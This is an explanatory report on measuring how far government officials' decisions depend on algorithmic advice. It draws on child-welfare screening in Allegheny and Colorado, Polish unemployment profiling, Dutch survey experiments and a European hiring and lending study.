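# How far government officials' decisions depend on algorithmic advice, and how to measure it

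## What it means for an official's decision to depend on a model's advice

Government agencies give many officials software that advises them on individual cases. Some of it scores people for risk, and some recommends an action. Newer tools use language models, AI systems that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise files or draft documents. A human usually still makes the formal decision. Researchers can measure how far that decision depends on the software, and a number have tried. The cases in the following sections all come from civilian administration and the courts.

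When someone calls the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the call worker has the caller's account and can look up hundreds of items of county data on the family. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from 1 to 20. A statistical model computes it from county records to estimate how likely the children are to end up in foster care or be the subject of another call. If the foster-care part of the score reaches 18, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. If the label appears and the worker sends an investigator, what would show that the software determined that decision?

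The record of that one call can't show whether the worker obeyed the label or had already decided while the caller was still talking. Comparing many calls can show whether workers' decisions changed after the tool arrived. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the scores that calls from the 19 months before the tool would have received, leaving out calls that the rules oblige workers to investigate. Workers had investigated 58% of the calls that would have fallen into the mandatory group, and they investigated 71% of such calls once the tool was running. The 71% alone would overstate the tool's influence, because workers were already investigating most of these calls before it arrived. Even the rise of 13 percentage points may not be entirely due to the tool, since this is a before-and-after comparison, though the researchers found no change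 in county policy or in the type of calls at the time.

### From no advice to a binding rule

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, describes four settings, from least to most reliant on an algorithm. In the first, officials get no algorithmic information. In the second, they get a prediction, such as a risk score. In the third, they get both a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome, and the official has no say.

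A prediction estimates what will happen, and a recommendation says what to do about it. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and that choice involves values as well as statistics. A county with few investigators could set the cut-off for its mandatory label at a score of 20 instead of 18 without changing the model. Albright argues that many different recommendations fit the same prediction, and that a recommendation can have its own effect, as it did when Kentucky added one to risk levels that judges could already see. Allegheny fits two of the settings, because most calls come with only a prediction, while those in the mandatory group come with something close to an instruction.

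The four settings describe an office's rules, but its staff may behave differently. If officials may refuse a recommendation but almost never do, it can amount to a de facto decision, meaning that the model's output settles the outcome even though a human formally decides. Staff can also give a model's advice little weight. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to old history, and they seldom changed the decision to match the score.

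Language models have added two forms of advice, the summary and the draft, and neither fits neatly on Albright's scale. A summary contains no prediction and need not recommend anything, but it determines what the official reads first, and perhaps all that the official reads. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the Disclosure and Barring Service, the British body that decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral it considers, about 1,200 cases a month. Illingworth found no published figure for the summaries' accuracy.

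A summary can tilt a case without containing a false statement. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news interviews and product reviews, then classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in about 22% of cases. With the interviews, one of the most common shifts was from negative to neutral, which could make a complaint about somebody's conduct seem less serious. The models were small or are now old, and nobody in the study used the summaries to make decisions, so the figure is weak evidence about error rates in a government office in 2026. The study is relevant here because it shows that summarising can change a source's tone. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found a similar effect in legal material, where the facts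 that models selected and the side their summaries seemed to favour changed with the legal role they were writing for.

A draft goes further because it gives the official complete reasoning and a conclusion. The official can rewrite it, but it stays as written unless they do. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision.

### Agreement, override and dependence

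The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the model's output, whatever the reason. The override rate is the share in which the official rejects or changes the output. Agencies can calculate both from their files, at least when the output is a plain recommendation. If the output is only a score, someone must first decide which scores count as advice to act. Dependence is the extent to which a decision would have been different if the model's output had been absent or different. Agencies cannot read this from their files, which record only what the official decided with the output the model actually gave.

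*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides notation that helps distinguish agreement from dependence. A is the model's output in a given case, here a recommendation either to investigate or to close. D(1) is the decision the official makes after seeing the output, and D(0) is the decision the same official would make on the same case without it. The official agrees with the model if D(1) equals A. The decision depends on the advice, in the sense that the advice changed it, if D(1) differs from D(0). Researchers can observe only one of these two decisions in any single case.

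Now imagine two offices that handle 100 cases each with the same software.

| What happens in the case | D(0) and A | D(1) and A | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official would have agreed anyway | same | same | 89 | 45 |
| Official switches to the advice | differ | same | 1 | 45 |
| Official disagrees and holds firm | differ | differ | 9 | 9 |
| Official moves away from the advice | same | differ | 1 | 1 |
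| **Agreement rate** | | | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Override rate** | | | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Decisions that the advice changed** | | | **2%** | **46%** |

Switching the software off would change two decisions in the northern office and 46 in the southern one, but an auditor with only the case files would see no difference between the offices. These figures don't show whether the northern officials are excellent or miss everything the software misses.

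If the auditor could also observe comparable cases that officials decided without advice, their decisions would match the recommendation they did not see in 90% of cases in the north and 46% in the south. Showing officials the advice would therefore raise agreement by zero points in the north and 44 points in the south. This rise equals the share of decisions that switch towards the advice minus the share that switch away from it, so dependence is at least that large.

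*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The software let the teams see a risk score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen families and hid it for the others. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams investigated the same share of families with the score as without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children any more often, so a measure of how often decisions agreed with the score would have shown little effect. But children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, and a broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The injury result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068),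 and the index result just passes it (p = 0.046).

The teams chose different children, investigating more of those who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the score summarized the family's history, which freed people to think about the current allegation. If that is right, the decisions depended a good deal on the advice, but hardly any of that dependence came from doing what a high score seemed to suggest.

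The definition also covers output that is different, which an accident in Allegheny County made it possible to test. A fault in the county's database queries fed wrong inputs to the model, so for a time some workers saw wrong scores. Among calls that belonged in the mandatory group, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to explain if the displayed score alone caused the rise from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers recognised these cases from the call and from the underlying records, which they could still open.

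### Errors in following and in refusing

None of the measures so far accounts for whether the advice was right. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The same official can do both in different cases. Measuring either requires knowing the right answer, which is easier in a laboratory than in a child-protection office. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure reliance in this way, and in 20 of them the participants were lay people or online crowd workers. In most of the experiments, participants make a decision, see the advice, and can then change their decision. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, this method cannot show whether someone relied on the advice if their first decision already matched it.

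Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Psychologists first studied it in settings such as aircraft cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition from that research, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a hotline worker sends an investigator because the score is 19, although the caller has described nothing that amounts to neglect. In an error of omission, the worker closes a call with a score of 3 and overlooks the one sentence in the caller's account that should have caused alarm.

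*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that both experts and novices stop checking automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not fix this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias with current AI tools too, and says its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

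The Allegheny fault provides evidence from real work. Workers investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They also investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. So they were catching some scores that were too high and some that were too low. But they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled calls, although some of those families may have warranted a visit on other grounds.

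Selective adherence, a different failing, means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. An official who accepts high risk scores for immigrants but rejects them for everyone else could override the software at an ordinary rate and still be discriminating, while attributing the decisions to the software. Detecting this requires comparing agreement rates across groups of people, because an overall rate would hide it. Selective adherence is not inevitable. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. The gap nearly closed when teams had the score, so low scores had some influence even when they went against habit. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

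### Following advice without trusting it

Asking officials whether they trust a tool is a poor way to measure their dependence on it, because reliance is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system in which they have little confidence. Allegheny seems to be an example. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites interviews in which the county's call screeners described the tool as unreliable and said they had learned little about how it worked, yet the jump in investigations coincided with the tool's arrival.

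Lack of time is the most obvious reason. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision aids. An official with a long queue may accept a doubtful recommendation because checking it would take the afternoon.

Fear of blame can make officials depend on advice even when they have time to judge a case themselves. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that when a judge setting bail releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when a judge jails a defendant who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for a mistaken release with whoever issued the recommendation, which is useful to the judge whether or not the recommendation is accurate. Concern for reputation can also make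 people depend on advice less. In the theoretical model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), following the algorithm signals low ability, so workers override it too often in order to look worth employing.

Rejecting a model's advice also takes effort. In Allegheny, the official has to persuade a supervisor. Elsewhere, the official may have to write a justification or use up goodwill that will be needed later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a budget. An official has a fixed number to use over a run of cases and does best by using one only when the gain exceeds the value of keeping it for later. With two cases and one override left, the value of keeping it is the average gain the official can expect from having it available in the second case. If that average is 5 on some scale of benefit and overriding now would gain 3, the official should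 let the advice stand, even knowing that overriding it would be better for the person concerned.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis loosely fit this account. When caseworkers departed from the usual assignment, they more often chose housing that had recently become available. They also departed from it more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the usual assignment from past decisions, and they concede that staffing schedules could explain the calendar pattern.

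### Two starting positions

Some people see heavy dependence on a model's advice as a loss in itself, one that accuracy does not make up for, because advice nobody questions moves power to people who answer to no one. A citizen can in principle ask the official who signed a decision to account for it, but the people who chose the outcome to predict, set the cut-off or wrote the instructions for the summary are harder to find. In Colorado the list of candidate inputs to the model is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps secret which of them the final model uses. The law may not help much either. In the United Kingdom, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), the special safeguards for automated decisions do not extend to cases with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result.

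Others start from the weaknesses of officials' unaided judgment. Two caseworkers with the same file can reach different decisions, so what happens to a family can depend on who was on shift. Decades of research, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, have found that statistical models outperform human experts at prediction tasks. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it. Unaided screening also misses many cases. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. People who take these findings seriously worry about a high override rate and want officials to depend more on models that predict better than they do.

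Each position rests on a factual premise that is often false. Officials do question advice, as Wildeman's transcripts show, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. On the other side, a better prediction is only part of a better decision. The Colorado score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care, but the teams had to judge whether a visit would help. A visit might do very little for a family that an investigator had seen the month before. Although the score predicted harm well, Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions by the algorithm alone would probably have turned out worse than those the teams made with access to the score.

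## Poland: job-centre clerks and the profiling of the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave the country's 340 or so local job centres a program that scored everyone on the unemployment register. The score put each person in one of three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, so officially the score was only advice. In the first half-year they changed about 6 results in every 1,000. Such a low rate suggests that the score determined the profile for a very large number of people, but agreement alone can't prove this, as the two imaginary offices showed. The Polish figure is also weakened as evidence because the clerks entered most of the data behind each score.

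### How the scoring worked

The program used 24 items of data, according to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*. Eight of them, including age, sex, disability and time out of work, were already on file from registration. The clerk collected the rest in an interview at the computer. The questions sounded open, but for each reply the clerk had to choose an answer from a fixed list, which the ministry advised clerks not to show to the person. The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 possible answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that these left out homelessness and criminal records, although people often mentioned both.

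Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant a less employable person. The ministry kept the points secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, won a court case to see them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed the scoring in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. People who had registered mainly to get help finding work received no points for that answer, while those who wanted health insurance received 4 and those who wanted a pre-retirement benefit received 8. Being a woman added one point.

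The table shows what followed from the total. The shares are ministry figures for 2015 to 2019, as reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021), a statistical review of the tool.

| Profile | Points | Help a person could apply for | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job placement, with more in "justified" cases | about 2% |
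| II | 23–59 | The full range, including training, work placements, subsidised jobs and start-up grants | 63–68% |
| III | 60–155 | Outsourced services and two optional programmes, which few offices offered | 29–35% |

The program's output mattered much more when it excluded people from help than when it made them eligible. A score of 60 or more, once the clerk accepted it, left a person almost no chance of getting help, while a place in profile II only made someone eligible. Job centres had too little money to help everyone in that group, so clerks still had to choose among them, and the centres earned bonuses for getting people into work. One manager told researchers that staff had to "pick raisins", meaning they had to spend the money on those most likely to find a job.

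### Six changes in a thousand

The ministry's records for the first half-year show that clerks changed 0.58% of all profiles assigned. About half of the clerks never changed one, and in 32% of job centres nobody did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the rate probably rose later but stayed below 4%.

Ministry officials took the low rate as evidence that the tool worked. They had not tested whether the score measured what it was supposed to, but reasoned that clerks would have objected in large numbers if it didn't. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry's own analysts knew at the time that clerks avoided making changes, which undermines the officials' reasoning.

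The clerks had practical reasons to avoid changing profiles. Anyone who changed one had to type in a justification, and the program displayed a highlighted reminder that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each clerk responsible for this work. In December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and one short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day.

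In November 2014 the ministry added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage corrections. If the override rate did rise afterwards, the list may have helped, but so may the lighter workload after offices finished profiling everyone already on the register. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and paid too little attention to working conditions like these. Training in scepticism would do little for a clerk who already thinks the score is wrong but has no time to write a justification.

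A 2019 survey asked one clerk at each of 190 job centres what they did when a profiling result seemed wrong. 18% said they always changed it, 40% said they usually did, and a third said they usually or always let it stand. The override rate therefore depends on both how often clerks thought a result was wrong and how often they then changed it, so a low rate isn't enough to show that they thought the results were right.

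If clerks changed half of the results they thought were wrong, an override rate of 4% would mean that they thought only 8% were wrong. That is surprisingly few, given that the questionnaire had no box for homelessness. Some clerks may have had no time to form an opinion, and some may have overstated in the survey how willing they were to make corrections. Others had dealt with the problem before the program calculated a result.

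### Choosing the answers

Homelessness was not on the list of obstacles to finding work, and clerks told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska what they did when a homeless person named it. Some ticked the nearest option, choosing "too much competition" if they thought the only problem was the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Some kept asking until the person mentioned something on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

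In the 2019 survey, 61% of clerks said that in at least half of their interviews they met a situation the list did not provide for, and 82% said they reworded questions at least that often. Many people also gave conditional answers. Some said they would move abroad if the pay was good enough, for example, and the clerk had to decide whether that counted as willingness to move.

One tick could change the result. A woman whose other answers add up to 57 points might say that she registered because she needs both a job and health insurance, but the program accepts only one main reason. If the clerk ticks help with finding work, her total stays at 57 and she can apply for the full range of help. If the clerk ticks health insurance, her total rises to 61 and she can apply for almost nothing. In both cases the clerk then accepts the result, and the ministry's records show that the clerk agreed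 with the computer.

The rate at which officials agree with a model is informative only if they don't determine its output themselves. A Polish clerk who had already decided on a profile could choose answers that produced it, so the decision would match the output even though the program had not influenced it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that caseworkers sometimes used the data they entered to influence the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, likewise found that clerks critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. It is hard to establish how often they did so because the program stored the boxes clerks ticked but not what unemployed people had told them.

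The unemployed could influence the score too. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, describes how some people gave answers designed to put them in profile III after the questionnaire began to circulate online. They wanted the health insurance that came with registration, and in that profile they could keep it without having to look for work.

### What the national rate hides

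Practice differed greatly between job centres. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, distinguishes clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, clerks who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and clerks who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A third of offices changed no profiles at all, which chance can hardly explain. If every clerk in the country had changed profiles at the national rate of 0.58%, an office that handled 1,000 people would have had about a 0.3% chance of changing none.

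Clerks in an office that never changed a result could have read out the questions and accepted whatever came up, or they could have steered the answers so carefully that they never needed to correct one. Dependence would be close to total in the first case but slight in the second, where an override rate of zero would badly overstate it.

The override rate can also overstate clerks' independence. Clerks in a third office might change 5% of profiles to fix glaring mistakes and accept the other 95% without thinking. Their override rate would make them look more independent than the clerks who steered the answers, although their decisions would depend far more on the program.

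Override figures also miss the effects a profile has after a clerk accepts it. In one office, clerks met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One clerk said she welcomed this because it left more time for people she could help. Clerks' decisions about how often to see people depended on the profile, but nobody could count them as accepted or rejected advice.

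It is also hard to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County, because Polish clerks did not assign profiles before 2014. They gave priority to groups named in the law, such as the long-term unemployed, and those groups included around 90% of everyone on the register. To find out what the score changed, a researcher would have to compare who received training or a subsidised job under each system, but the reform that introduced the score also changed the eligibility rules.

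### Who chose the points

Clerks who accepted a score also accepted choices that the ministry had made out of public view. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur traced those choices through internal documents and interviews. A team from the ministry and eight job centres discussed and settled the questions and the first version of the points, and a statistician joined only later to adjust the result. The first version was ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law that the program was supposed to apply. One participant recalled working "a bit in the dark" because the outline of the law was secret.

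The law required help to be appropriate to each person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider but gave them no weights, so job centres had to judge each case. The program replaced that judgment with fixed points and cut-offs, which the team set so as to put a pre-chosen share of people in each profile. It first aimed to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% each in profiles I and III. The ministry later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. Parliament had no part in either decision. In practice, about twice as many people were placed in profile III as planned under the later target.

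Some of the answers also conflicted with the law. For example, the program counted willingness to work without a contract in a person's favour, although Poland's labour code requires a written contract.

It is doubtful whether clerks had good reason to agree with the score as often as they did. Most countries that profile job-seekers, including Austria, have used a model that predicts how likely a person is to stay unemployed, and officials can check such a prediction against what happens. The Polish score was supposed to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe. Its designers adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how closely the answers to a set of questions vary together, rather than basing them on how much each factor affected people's chances of finding work. As a result, knowing no foreign language added 7 points, while being out of work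 for between one and two years added only 2. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues conclude that nobody knows what the tool measured. For the same reason, nobody can say how many of the profiles that clerks accepted were wrong, so their over-reliance can't be calculated even in principle.

### The end of profiling

In 2016 the ministry asked job centres for their views on the system, and 327 replied. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% called profiling useless in their daily work. Flaszyńska reports the slightly narrower finding that 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, while another 21.4% found it hard to say. About 80% wanted the rules changed, and 88% thought the law offered the wrong kinds of help for each profile. Polish job centres, like the call screeners in Allegheny, went along with a tool that many of them did not think highly of.

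The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found that in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the profiling questions, which could put them in the wrong profile. It also found that compulsory profiling made it harder to treat people as individuals and give them equal access to help. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III.

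The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that the government had breached the constitution by using a regulation, instead of an act of parliament, to specify which personal data the system would use. The tribunal upheld the lack of a separate right of appeal against a profile. In an order issued the same day, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018), the judges added that the law had never settled whether the computer's result was binding. Clerks could change the result only because the software and the ministry's manual allowed it, and the judges thought that an act of parliament had to settle the point.

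Parliament abolished profiling from 15 June 2019. Job centres kept a revised version of the questionnaire as an optional aid, and clerks could again offer any form of help to anyone. Because the legal limits on help ended on the same day as the compulsory score, comparing decisions before and after the change cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the limits. If people who would once have been in profile III started to receive more training, researchers could not tell whether clerks had been following the score or only obeying the restrictions attached to it.

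## The Netherlands: experiments on whether civil servants over-trust algorithms

Researchers can avoid the problems in the Polish records with a survey experiment, in which many people decide the same invented case and one detail varies at random. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same advice. The first two experiments involved 605 and 904 citizens, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. None of the three groups deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

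### Three teachers and two sources of advice

Each participant played a board member at a fictional secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two, and had to choose whose contract not to renew. The participant received a short written evaluation of each teacher by a human resources officer, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. One evaluation was positive, one was mixed and one was negative, and the scores were 4, 6 and 8.

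The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, so anyone who acted on the score had to go against the evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took this idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a record of good work.

Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, while the rest read that consultants had. Both groups also read that the scores had proved 95% accurate in predicting teachers' performance.

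Earlier experiments on risk scores compared people who saw an algorithm's advice with people who saw none. If the two groups decide differently, those with advice may be trusting it because it comes from a machine, or they may be responding to any number that seems expert. Comparing the algorithm's advice with advice from consultants separates these two explanations.

The first two experiments took place in early 2020 with members of the public, which makes some sense because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The civil servants, who took part in February 2021, came from ministries, provinces, municipalities, water boards, defence and the police.

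### How many people followed the score

The table gives the share of each group that dropped the lowest-scoring teacher. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the label made no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean people followed the algorithm more than they followed the consultants.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
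| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

Among the citizens, the differences could easily be due to chance. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled the two experiments, 11.1% of people followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, an odds ratio of 1.07 with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. At the top of that range, the algorithm label would raise the share from 10.5% to about 15%, so the results are compatible with slightly more deference to algorithms, but not much more.

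The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants. But in every group, most people (between 77% and 89%) rejected the score and dropped the teacher with the negative evaluation.

### The effect of a surname

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher who scored 4 had a typical Dutch surname, and for others her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This group often faces negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. This part of the analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent.

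| Share who dropped the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, 12.3% of the citizens acted on the low score when the teacher was named El Amrani and 8.6% when she had a Dutch name (odds ratio 1.50). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

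The evidence for this is fairly weak. The result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 on a two-sided test). A one-sided test assumes that any effect will be in the predicted direction, but the effect later found among the civil servants was in the opposite direction.

Nearly all of the gap also came from people who thought they were reading consultants' scores. With the algorithm's scores, the surname made a difference of one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that the algorithm made the bias worse. They had expected it to, because its apparent neutrality might make people feel free to act on their prejudices. They treat the bias as common to both kinds of advice, since the difference between the two gaps could be chance (p = 0.147). That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for selective adherence to algorithms comes mostly from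 people who were not looking at an algorithm's score.

The civil servants were less likely to act on the low score when the teacher was El Amrani (5.0%, compared with 8.3% otherwise; odds ratio 0.57, p = 0.020).

### The childcare benefits scandal

Between the second experiment and the third, the Dutch government fell over a scandal that closely resembled the invented case. The tax authorities had used a self-learning algorithm to flag high-risk applicants for childcare benefits, and nationality was one of its criteria. Staff checked the flagged applications by hand, sometimes after asking for more information. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government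 resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials wary of both algorithms and discrimination. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not significant.

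This is consistent with their explanation but does little to confirm it. The gap among those 498 people is still in the same direction, and a group that small could easily fail to show a significant result even if the wariness were real. People who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought would look good, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept as plausible. They were answering through a panel linked to the government, a few weeks after a national scandal about discrimination. Professional training may also make officials less prejudiced than the public, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other researchers have found discrimination among trained officials. The study had no civil servants' answers from before the scandal, which would have helped to settle the matter.

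If the scandal did make officials warier of algorithms, then their deference can change quickly, and an agency that measured it once could not rely on the figure for long. The researchers could not tell how long the wariness would last.

The scandal itself is harder to use as evidence of dependence. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. Officials may have accepted accusations they would have doubted if the algorithm had not flagged the family. But officials with the same biases as the algorithm might have pursued many of the same families without it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the flagged families with similar families the algorithm had not flagged.

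### What an invented case leaves out

The Dutch experiments are well suited to isolating the effect of the word "algorithm". Participants saw the same scores and evaluations with randomly assigned labels, so the label is the only systematic difference between the groups. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also preregistered their predictions for the first two experiments and repeated the test on separate samples.

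But the experiments did not measure how much people's choices depended on a score from either source, because every participant saw a score.

The algorithm's scores may have changed very few decisions. Of the citizens who saw them, 11.1% dropped the teacher with the lowest score, but 9.0% dropped the teacher whom neither source had ranked last. Some of the people who seemed to follow the score may therefore have been choosing carelessly.

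Most participants who rejected the score did what the human resources officer's evaluation suggested, so the high rejection rate is not proof of independent judgment either. The three teachers were fictional, so there is no fact about which was the worst and no way to tell whether these participants were right. A participant who believed the scores were 95% accurate had a good reason to follow them.

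The invented case also made it unusually easy to see a reason to doubt the score. The conflicting evaluation appeared beside the score in a small table, whereas a caseworker may have to read a long file to find conflicting evidence, and one who trusts the tool may never open the file. The experiments therefore tested whether people follow advice despite a visible warning, but not whether receiving advice stops them from looking for one. Queues of waiting people and the need to persuade a supervisor discouraged Polish clerks from making changes, and participants in these experiments faced neither.

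*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, argues that frontline staff under time pressure fall back on the algorithm's recommendation. It compares agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms, using national data from 2010 to 2023. The number of investigations did not rise, but the share in which investigators confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. That could happen if staff stopped thinking carefully about which families to investigate. This evidence is indirect, because national totals don't show whether a particular worker followed a recommendation. The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts behaved quite differently, ignoring middling scores and explaining away high ones. To measure how far officials depend on algorithmic advice in real cases, researchers have to vary the advice that officials get at work, as they did in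 bail hearings in Wisconsin.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, did include a group without advice in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were not officials, so the results apply to government only to the extent that officials behave like these professionals. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

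The researchers first recruited about 500 people as "applicants", who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The applicants also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or to lend to. They earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

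One group chose without help. A second received grades from an AI system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third received grades from a system the researchers called fair, which ignored both characteristics. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told participants which system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

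The warning seems to have made no difference, as the professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one and judged the two equally fair. They didn't follow either system very often. Even when the system preferred one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The advice had only a weak influence on each choice, but it changed the overall pattern of discrimination. An auditor who saw only the 55% might miss this. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair system showed no such preference, and those with the discriminatory system tended to favour men. The discriminatory system also reduced Italian applicants' chances.

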